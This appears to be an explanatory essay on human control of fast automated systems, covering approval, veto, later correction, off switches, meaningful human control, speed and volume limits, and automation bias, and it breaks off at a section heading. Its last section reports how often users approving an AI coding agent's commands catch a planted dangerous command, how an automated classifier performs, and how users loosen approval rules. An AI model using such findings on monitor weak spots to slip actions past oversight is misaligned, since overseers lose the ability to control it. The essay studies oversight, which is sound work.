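# Human control of fast automated decisions: whether later review and an off switch are enough

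## What human control means and the four ways a person can intervene

An automated decision system is software whose output takes effect on people, money or machines, whether or not a person approves each output. Banks use such systems to refuse suspicious payments, benefit offices to calculate entitlements, airlines to keep aircraft from colliding, and armies to shoot down incoming rockets. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by operating other software, are also automated decision systems. Human control is the influence people keep over what these systems do. People may be able to prevent an output, change it, undo it, or stop the system. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about how much of this influence is enough, especially when a system produces outputs faster, or in greater numbers, than anyone can check.

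When a customer taps a card in a shop, for example, the bank's fraud filter compares the amount, place and time with the customer's earlier purchases, computes a score for the likelihood of fraud, and blocks the payment if the score passes a threshold the bank has chosen. This takes a fraction of a second, and usually nobody at the bank knows that the payment exists. The bank can give a member of staff a say in the decision in four ways.

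### Four interventions

Under *approval*, a person must consent before an output takes effect. For example, the filter proposes blocking a payment, and an analyst has to confirm the block. If the analyst is away, the payment goes through, whether the card's owner or a thief is making it. The bank could instead hold every suspicious payment until the analyst releases it. The payment is then the output that needs consent, and if the analyst is away, bills go unpaid and customers are stuck at the till. Customers therefore learn little from a bank's claim that "a human approves" unless the bank also says whether the person approves blocks or payments.

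Under *rejection*, or veto, the output takes effect unless a person stops it in the time allowed. For example, the filter announces a block that takes effect after twenty seconds unless the analyst overrules it. Suppose two banks have equally good analysts, identical screens and the same twenty seconds, but one requires approval and the other allows a veto. If each analyst has time to look at one case in ten, the first bank will block at most a tenth of what its filter proposes, and the second will block at least nine tenths.

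In *retroactive modification*, a person changes, cancels or compensates for a decision after it has taken effect. For example, when a customer calls, a clerk may lift the block, narrow it to a single merchant, or refund the late fee the customer paid because a bill bounced. If nobody acts, the decision stands even if it is wrong. People easily confuse this with *retroactive review*, the examination of past decisions. A review may lead the bank to reverse an old block, choose a new threshold for future payments, or do nothing. If the bank only raises the threshold, that doesn't help the customers it has already wrongly blocked.

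An *off switch* is any means by which a person can halt the whole system rather than a single decision. The filter keeps running unless a manager uses the switch. Switching it off prevents new blocks, but existing ones stay in place until someone lifts them. The bank also needs to decide beforehand whether all payments will go through unscreened or all will stop while the filter is off.

| Intervention | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | What the act reaches |
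|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the output takes effect | The output never takes effect | One decision |
| Rejection (veto) | Before the output takes effect, within a time limit | The output takes effect | One decision |
| Retroactive modification | After the output has taken effect | The decision stands | One past decision, or a batch of them |
| Off switch | At any moment while the system runs | The system keeps running | The whole process from then on; past decisions stay as they are |

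### Gates, switches and the missing refund

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their work led to a ten-step scale, the "levels of automation", which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that does everything and ignores the person. Level 5 corresponds to approval: the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. Level 6 corresponds to rejection: the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, who needs that information to modify the decision retroactively. But the scale has no step for undoing an action, and level 7 doesn't specify whether the person can reverse what the computer did.

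On this scale the move from level 5 to level 6 looks like one more notch of machine authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the human's role changes in kind at that point, and they propose to classify human involvement by cause and effect. A person is "in the loop", on their definition, if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. She is "on the loop" if the process produces its output by default, but she can step in to prevent, modify or override that output, or to interfere with the process itself. Approval is thus a necessary part of the decision, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A veto is a correction from outside, which they compare to a switch. (Their switch can act on a single output, so it is a wider notion than an off switch; an off switch would count as interference with the process itself.)

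The classification is purely causal. An analyst who confirms every block without reading a word is still a gate, because no block would occur without her click. An attentive analyst who watches each block and rightly leaves it alone makes no causal difference to any of them. Baum and Laux accept both results, odd as they may look, but add that the attentive analyst's watching still matters because she would have stopped a faulty block. They address the quality of a person's involvement in a separate definition. A "human overseer" is someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to do so and to intervene, in a way that substantially reduces the risk. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux conclude that a bank might meet that wording by putting a clerk at the gate, however little the clerk does there,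 but that a well-prepared person with a veto may come closer than the clerk to the effective human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

Baum and Laux distinguish intervention during operation, which they call synchronous, from periodic review, which they call asynchronous, and both from limits that people set before the system runs. Intervention is synchronous if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If the bank held back all of the day's blocks until a reviewer had gone through them at night, her review would count as synchronous. A review that comes after the effect can shape only later decisions, for instance when the reviewer adjusts a parameter or has the system retrained.

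A clerk who lifts yesterday's block reverses a decision that has already taken effect, and neither the synchronous nor the asynchronous mode describes that. She is too late to prevent the block, since the customer left the shop without the groceries a day ago, and she is not shaping future decisions, since the filter will treat the next payment exactly as before. Baum and Laux could reply that handling complaints is a separate process in which the clerk is the gate, because no refund leaves the bank without her. Their account allows this reply, since they say that how any case is classified depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. On that reading, however, the refund looks like one more decision among many, while the customer wants it to undo an earlier one and will judge it by how much of the harm it undoes.

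Baum and Laux aim to describe human involvement while a system is operating, and they place auditing after the fact outside their scope. But anyone who wants to rely on later correction as a form of control needs a category for it, which their scheme lacks.

### Why "in the loop" is a disputed term

Baum and Laux try to fix the vocabulary of loops, while others want to abandon it. The terms are common largely because of the debate on weapons, where Human Rights Watch gave them a simple meaning in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so without any human input. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a military lawyer in the US Army, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using the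 idea and raises four objections to it.

One problem is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on which process is meant. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, because she steers and decides when to turn the cruise control on, but she is on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. Similarly, with the card-payment filter, the bank's staff are at best on the loop for a single payment, but they are in the loop for "fraud prevention", which includes the investigators who take the customer's call the next morning, and the bank can truthfully say so in its annual report.

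DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for what the person does. In the US Army's system for shooting down rockets and mortar rounds, an operator certifies the target but has so little time before the system fires that some critics consider the human out of the loop. The label "in the loop" gives little assurance of safety because it covers so many roles. DiNapoli cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine that a human in the loop may play, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job.

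His third complaint is that talk of loops tends to hide the role of the people who built the machine. When the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy's investigation blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. His fourth complaint is that the metaphor puts the machine at the centre and defines the human's position in relation to it. This is a point about emphasis and matters less than the others.

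The causal version does not solve the boundary problem. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a person's role depends on which process is being considered, and they describe a self-driving car whose occupant is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the choice of route. Their definitions do give a definite answer once someone has fixed the process. They also agree with DiNapoli that a person's position in the process is not enough to ensure the quality of oversight. The words "approval" and "veto" are more practical than either loop term, because anyone who uses them can immediately be asked which output needs consent, or who may block it and for how long.

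### Meaningful human control

DiNapoli would replace the loop with the standard of *meaningful human control*, which requires that people have enough influence over a system, and understand it well enough, to direct it and answer for what it does. He traces the cause of this standard as an international principle to a 2014 briefing paper, but the phrase had already appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons. The UK government had promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Meanwhile, its Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Article 36 concluded that the government's promise needed to specify what human control meant.

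Article 36 proposed three requirements for human control. The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The second requirement is effectively a requirement for human approval, and Article 36 wanted it to apply to each individual attack. The organization considered it obvious that a human who only sets some of the mission's parameters beforehand does not have sufficient control.

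The phrase was soon used without that condition. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, observed that people had begun to speak of meaningful human control without saying whether they meant control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. The bank likewise has to choose between requiring control over the filter and requiring control over each block. Control over the filter is a much weaker requirement, and an off switch could satisfy only that one.

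By 2016, "meaningful human control" had become a working term in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes (2016) reduced it to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for those talks: it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They admit that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the parties still have to agree on a definition. Their own list of elements includes predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, accountability, and "timely" human action with the potential for timely intervention. They let "timely" range from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system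 to intervene. This reading is so broad that a safety cut-out that no person triggers could count as intervention, and so could a correction made days later.

Other bodies have set stricter definitions, but these differ on whether a person must be able to intervene, which is the point that matters for fast systems. DiNapoli compares four of them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control asks for enough time to deliberate on the target and a means of rapidly aborting the attack, which amounts to approval plus a way to stop. The Red Cross asks for human supervision and the ability to intervene, along with restrictions on tasks, targets, area and duration. Article 36's later definition also includes the potential for timely intervention. Only the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, leaves out any ability to intervene and bases control on informed decisions,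 testing and training.

DiNapoli sides with the think tank. He proposes that human control is generally meaningful if a human keeps the ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes. He rejects a duty to keep intervention possible, partly because it conflicts with the practice of at least thirty states, which already operate defensive weapons with some autonomy. But a widespread practice does not show that the people engaged in it are in control, since they may only have accepted less control in return for speed.

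### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a philosophical account, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, of when people are responsible for their everyday actions. On that account, a person controls an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper treats the automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

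*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Good results alone do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a payment filter that blocks cards from a district where fraud used to be common may catch many thieves, but it responds to an address, while the bank's reason for having the filter is to stop theft. The test is whether the filter would block an honest resident of that district from buying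 a washing machine.

*Tracing* requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who helps design, program, operate or deploy it and who meets two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, first, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and second, that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink before driving. If the bank's programmers know how often the filter errs but think blocked customers are someone else's responsibility, while the head of customer service accepts responsibility for the blocks but believes the filter hardly ever errs, nobody meets both conditions. The result is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly be held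 responsible because none had enough control or knowledge.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets them, and is guilty for that reason. The conditions also don't settle whose reasons a system should track. The filter may need to track those of the bank, the shop, the cardholder and the law, which can conflict. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, follows the concept from weapons into automated driving and robotic surgery and finds still no generally accepted way to apply it.

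Tracking and tracing change the role of timing in human control. Some writers on weapons hold that a human must make a decision close in time to each attack. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that a person can be in control without being near the event in space or time, but they doubt that present procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. Neither tracking nor tracing explicitly requires a person to approve or veto outputs, so a system might in principle satisfy both even if no human looked at any single output before it took effect.

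That possibility matters because speed threatens two of the interventions, approval and veto. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that putting a person in or on the loop does not guarantee that the person is effective, particularly when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. If the bank's analyst cannot approve or veto a decision before the customer has left the till, the bank can still lift a wrong block the next day or turn the filter off. Are those two powers enough to keep the filter under human control?

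## The argument that speed rules out real-time control

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a lecture in Chicago disputing the common belief that people can interfere with machines at any time because they built them. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they make. But he argued that a machine can work so fast that it finishes a task long before they understand how it did the task. He compared them to a driver who brakes only after the car has hit the wall. People can still criticise the machine, he wrote, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

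One of Wiener's cases was a program that played checkers and learned from its games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat its programmer. The programmer knew which features of the board it took into account, but he could not foresee how it would weigh them or what tactics it would use. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with what the machines can do.

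The argument from speed that is common today starts from the same observation and ends somewhere else:

1. The system acts faster than a person can perceive what is happening, understand it and respond.
2. To control a system in real time, a person must do all three before the harm occurs.
3. Slowing the system down enough to allow this would destroy its value.
4. Human control must therefore come afterwards, through review, or consist in the power to shut the system down.

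Wiener is hard to cite in support of the last step, because he thought late criticism was useless for preventing a disaster, and a review held the next day is late criticism.

The first two steps are familiar from the debate on weapons. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes the usual challenge that armed forces want AI because it processes information and acts faster than people can, but that same speed makes human oversight impossible. An essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, similarly holds that people have no time for a meaningful intervention once machines calculate in nanoseconds.

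However, "too fast to check" can mean two things. A single decision may do its harm before anyone can react, which is a problem of *latency*. Or there may be too many decisions for people to review them all, even if each could wait a week. This is a problem of *volume*, and it has different remedies.

### Latency

Let *d* be the detection delay, the time between the first wrong output and the moment a person knows that something is wrong. Let *u* be the time the person then needs to understand the situation well enough to choose a response, *a* the time it takes to carry the response out, and *h* the time between the wrong output and the harm. The person can prevent the harm only if

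*d* + *u* + *a* < *h*.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter wrongly blocks a card. The case appears on an analyst's screen after two seconds, she takes fifteen to read it, and she needs one more to lift the block. Those eighteen seconds are fast enough if the customer waits at the till for a minute, but too slow if the card terminal times out after ten seconds. The time the filter took to compute its score makes no difference. Hiring a second analyst would not help either, because two people do not read a single case faster than one.

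The best-known evidence that some events are too fast for people comes from the stock market. Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, and his colleagues searched price records from January 2006 to February 2011 and found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* defines each of these "mini flash crashes" as an unbroken rise or fall of at least 0.8% in the price of a single stock. According to the university's announcement of the study, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a person needs about one second to react to a possible danger, and even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that he is in trouble. Trading chips operate in a fraction of a millisecond. Even in the longest of these events, a trader who took one second to react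 would have only about half a second left to work out what was happening and respond.

Johnson's team also found that such events became much more frequent as their duration fell below human reaction times, and concluded that ultrafast trading programs caused them. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, are less sure that the programs are the cause. They counted similar price jumps in 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the 2021 total came from a few days in January, when a short squeeze forced traders who had bet on falling prices to buy shares back. On 28 January alone there were 492 jumps, 444 of them in American Airlines stock.

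Most jumps came just after the main trading session opened or closed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before they began. Henrichs and colleagues therefore suspect that the main cause is a brief shortage of standing offers to buy and sell. Traders cancel their offers, gaps open up between the remaining prices, and the next order moves the price a long way. A human trader can cancel an offer or place that order as easily as a program can. Henrichs and colleagues do not rule out other causes, and they did not have the full record of offers needed to settle the matter. But the dispute over who starts the jumps makes no difference to latency, because a jump is over before anyone can step in.

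Larger crashes last longer. Minutes are enough time to notice a crash and press a button, but far too little to explain it fully. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index dropped by almost 1,000 points, according to *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. The Red Cross essay puts the loss at 600 points within minutes and reports that finding the cause took years. After a similar upheaval in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014, official investigators found no single clear cause, according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. But a person doesn't always need a full explanation. A trader who sees prices collapse can stop trading without knowing why. How much time *u* takes therefore depends on the intervention. Deciding which of a thousand trades were mistakes takes much more understanding than stopping all of them.

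Missile defence has to be fast because incoming missiles are fast. The Red Cross essay cites Phalanx and SeaRAM, ship-mounted weapons that detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds. An operator can hardly control them once they are active. The US Navy's Aegis system, which Davidovic describes, can also search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once, so its crew has many targets to deal with as well as little time.

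At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in the second that a person who is watching the road needs to react to a danger. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz recounts a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to recognise the white side of a lorry trailer against a bright sky. The driver had relied on the car's autonomous features and become distracted, so he did not brake either. He lost the time he needed because he wasn't looking at the road, not because the car acted too fast. The detection delay therefore depends partly on how automation affects people's attention, and it can grow even if the machine gets no faster.

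### Volume

Suppose a company's system makes 10 million decisions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Checking them all would take about 83,000 hours of work every day. A reviewer working eight hours without a break can check 960 decisions, so the company would need about 10,400 reviewers.

The obstacle here is the cost of hiring so many reviewers, not the speed of the decisions. Ten thousand reviewers can check ten million decisions, but they cannot stop a price jump that lasts one second. The company could also have people check only some decisions. If it can identify the 1% in which a mistake would be serious, a little over 100 reviewers are enough. This works only if it picks that 1% well, because nobody will review a serious mistake among the other 9.9 million decisions.

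If there are too few reviewers, a high volume of decisions can cause long delays. Suppose the company hires 5,000 people and lets no decision take effect until one of them has approved it. They get through 4.8 million a day, and the other 5.2 million are added to a backlog that grows by the same amount every day. After a week the backlog exceeds 36 million decisions, which is more than seven days' work for the entire staff, so a customer whose case joins the end of the queue waits more than a week for an answer that took the computer a millisecond. If decisions instead took effect unless a reviewer vetoed them, nobody would wait, but more than half would take effect without anyone having seen them.

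### Fast decisions and slow harms

Some systems act faster than people can respond, and the evidence for this is strong in the cases of price jumps and ship defence. But speed rules out human control only if the harm also comes too quickly for a person to prevent it, and often it does not. A benefit office's software may decide to cut a claimant's payment in a few milliseconds, but if the first reduced payment is not due for three weeks, an official has that long to reverse the decision before the claimant is short of rent. If the office cannot check such decisions in time, the problem is that it has too few officials for the volume of decisions, not that the software is too fast.

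Harm can also build up gradually. Each trade in the crash of 2010 took a tiny fraction of a second, but the crash took minutes. Someone who reacted after one minute could still have stopped thousands of trades. Likewise, a filter that starts blocking every card from one region does most of its damage over the following hours. For such processes, *h* should measure the time until the total harm becomes serious, which may be long enough for a person to act. A missile fired at an airliner leaves no such time, because the first wrong output does all the damage.

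People can also make some decisions before the alarm. The commander of a ship with Aegis chooses beforehand among "doctrines", which set how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat. Davidovic argues that in this way the commander's intent can govern the system's behaviour without the commander making every decision. The conclusion of the argument from speed is therefore too narrow. Even if people can't intervene in real time, they can set limits before the system starts, as well as review its decisions and shut it down. Whether such limits are enough is a separate question.

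Another weakness of the conclusion is that it treats the off switch as a substitute for real-time control. To prevent a harm with an off switch, a person has to see it coming, understand it and act in time, just as she would with a veto. Wiener warned that people might not know when to turn a fast machine off until it was too late. Using the switch does take less understanding than vetoing the right decision, and the switch can still limit a harm that builds up. But it is no better than a veto at stopping a single output that does its damage within a second.

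### Who makes time scarce?

The claim that slowing the system would destroy its value is often the weakest part of the argument. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) look at military systems that advise people but leave the decision to them. They distinguish two reasons those people may be short of time. Time is *inherently* scarce if the situation allows little of it, as when a missile is on its way. The scarcity is *induced* if an organisation requires people to decide as fast as the machine produces recommendations. Their example of induced scarcity is the reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, where, according to anonymous Israeli sources, superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

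An organisation can't slow down an incoming missile, but it can change a quota. A bank that gives its analysts twenty seconds per case because it has hired too few of them can't cite that limit as proof that human control is impossible. A useful test is to ask what anyone would lose if the decision took ten minutes longer. The crew of a ship under attack might lose their lives, and customers in a shop would abandon their groceries, but a benefit claimant would lose nothing and might welcome the extra time.

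Trading does not fit neatly into either category. A firm that pauses for ten seconds before each trade will lose to rivals that don't, so time is as scarce for the firm as it is for the ship. But this scarcity comes from competition, not from any physical limit. An exchange or a regulator could end it by slowing all firms equally, though no single firm can. Amoroso and colleagues describe a similar race between armies, in which each power speeds up its decisions for fear that its adversaries will be faster, and commanders who once had time to deliberate have to decide in seconds. Premise 3 may thus be true for each competitor but not for all of them together. Armies have a harder time slowing down together than trading firms do, because they have no exchange that can impose a common speed.

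### Nuclear early warning

The minutes after a warning of a nuclear attack are perhaps the clearest case of time being inherently scarce. A missile usually hits less than 30 minutes after launch. Within that time, people have to detect the launch, establish whether it is real, inform the political leadership and decide on a response. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will make fewer errors and, by working faster, give leaders more time to think.

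Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the leaders would gain time. If AI saves four minutes in detecting a launch, but people then need five minutes to check whether the AI is right, the leaders have one minute less than before. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why the check could take a long time.

First, high accuracy in tests does not establish whether a particular warning is correct. Suppose a detector examines the sky once a second and mistakes something harmless for an attack only once in 100 million times. It would still raise a false alarm about every three years. Since a nuclear response to a false alarm would be a catastrophe, people must examine every alarm closely, however good the detector's record is. Second, researchers who deliberately try to fool AI systems have found that these systems make mistakes no human observer would make, so the people who check warnings cannot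 rely on their sense of which mistakes are likely. Third, the reasoning of many AI systems is opaque, so it takes time to find out what a warning is based on.

None of this proves that AI must leave leaders with less time. Amoroso and colleagues do not measure either the time saved or the time spent on checking, and they claim only that checking may take as much time as AI saves, or more. Warnings from present systems need checking too, so only the extra checking that AI requires should be counted against the time it saves. If AI also helped people compare a warning with independent evidence, as Agahi's remark about verification suggests, it could save time overall. The argument does show that faster detection doesn't necessarily give leaders more time to decide, and anyone who promises them more time should have to measure both the time saved and the time spent on checking.

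In the early-warning case told most often, an officer used the little time he had to judge whether an alarm was real. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States was unlikely to begin an attack with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested, so he decided that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov was later reprimanded for not following protocol.

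He could judge the alarm quickly because he already knew how a first strike would probably look and how far to trust the equipment. He did not have to find out why the system had gone wrong. One lucky outcome can't show how often officers would judge correctly, and if the system had reported five hundred missiles, the same reasoning would have favored treating the alarm as real. But the case does show that half an hour can be long enough for a person to contribute.

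Even here, the time to decide is short partly because of government policy. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that the fear of falling behind in AI could push a nuclear-armed state to adopt "launch on warning" or "launch under attack", policies of firing back before the attack is over. A state with such a policy has to decide while the missiles are in the air, whereas a state confident that enough of its weapons would survive can wait until it knows whether anything has exploded.

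For now, governments appear to be moving cautiously. In the War on the Rocks interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon than other uses of AI. They also note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That commitment does not specify how much time humans must have to exercise control.

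### When the machine decides better

Davidovic objects that even when people have time to check a decision, the check may make things worse. Some weapons have to respond at superhuman speed. Others use hundreds of drones that exchange information and change their behaviour from moment to moment, so an operator can't make sense of what they are doing. Whether such a system works better with a human in the loop is a question of fact. Where it doesn't, she argues, it will be very hard to justify including the human on grounds of safety.

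Even a competent reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of those errors but also overturns 1% of the 99,900 correct decisions, which adds 999 new errors. Her work is worthwhile only if an error she corrects would have done more than about twelve times as much harm as one she introduces.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine on average can still be worth having if she catches serious enough errors. If the 80 errors would each have killed someone, and the 999 wrong reversals each mean a phone call and an hour's delay, the review is well worth having. Amoroso and colleagues defend human control as a *fail-safe*, with people there to catch failures that the system itself cannot correct. They think this is promising because human perception is robust in some situations where AI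 fails. A person who is worse overall but makes different mistakes can still make the system safer. Amoroso and colleagues also think that, safety aside, people must be present so that someone is accountable and a moral agent makes the decision. Davidovic doubts that it makes a moral difference whether an operator picks one target or defines a class of targets on equally good information.

But the fail-safe works only if people's mistakes differ from the machine's, and Davidovic describes how developers can unintentionally remove that difference. They test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep distrusting a correct identification whenever something that looks like a school bus stands beside the target, the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the operators then correctly agree with the machine more often. After many such changes, the screen shows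 the operators what makes them agree. They are more accurate in the tests, but if the object really is a school bus, they may no longer have the information that would have made them hesitate.

Neither side backs its case with experiments that compare the same system with and without a human check. Their arguments still allow a distinction between cases based on the time available. If a ship has seconds to shoot down a missile, requiring approval for each shot could sink it, and Davidovic's objection holds. An officer with several minutes, independent evidence and permission to reject the machine's recommendation is a plausible fail-safe. But if his superiors punish him for every delay, he may confirm whatever the machine recommends, which would add a few minutes without making the process safer.

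## How approval and rejection work under time pressure

A person who has time to stop a wrong output must still disagree with it. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that people often follow a machine's output even when the evidence against it is on their screen. Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*.

### A simulated flight with a fallible assistant

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a highly simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

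Each student faced 100 events. The computer gave the right instruction for 88 of them, no instruction for six, and a wrong instruction for six. The students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, or 41%, while those without a computer missed 3% of the same events. The students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

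The students with the computer still did better overall, handling about 89 events correctly against 84 for the others. But someone who followed every instruction and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The students caught fewer than half of the computer's twelve mistakes, and they lost about as many points by mishandling events it had announced correctly as they gained from those catches, so their checking added less than one correct response per hundred events.

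These participants were students earning course credit, and no lives were at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related test in which pilots did no better. Before a simulated flight, the experimenters reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the warning system then falsely indicated a fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

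Experience doesn't seem to protect doctors from being misled by an AI system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, however experienced they were.

Skitka also tested some remedies with 144 other students. Adding a second crew member to share the monitoring made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students that they *must* check the computer, rather than that they could, had no reliable effect. Only an explicit warning about automation bias helped. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after the normal training. The warning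 did not help them notice events that the computer had failed to announce.

Neither approval nor veto covers those unannounced events, because a person can approve or veto only what the system puts forward. If a bank's fraud filter fails to flag a theft, no case appears on the analyst's screen. She could find the theft only by watching the payments herself, which is the work the bank bought the filter to do.

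### Long watches

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens, which makes it hard to watch for rare faults. People also lose skills they no longer practise, so someone who has watched a machine for years may be badly prepared to take over from it.

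Partly self-driving cars require this kind of watching. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, cites studies in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control from the automation and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds and roughly a kilometre in 30 to 40. A window long enough for an alert driver may therefore be far too short for someone supervising the automation.

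### Approving an AI agent's commands

Many programmers who use AI agents to write software now have to approve the agents' actions every day. Claude Code, for example, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer and, in its manual mode, asks permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

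A careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Measuring how well people check requires showing them a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request on each tester's screen partway through a session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. That 5% is little better than chance, since a person who refused requests at random, at the 3% rate of ordinary users, would catch 3% of dangerous commands.

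Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. People may guard their own files more carefully and tire less quickly of work they care about. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from the older research on attention.

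The automated check, a classifier that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught, so they were a poor backup for it. They might do better if they saw only a few requests a day and knew that the classifier had already removed the easy cases.

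Many users have weakened the approval requirement themselves. By June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests.

### What oversight policies ask of people

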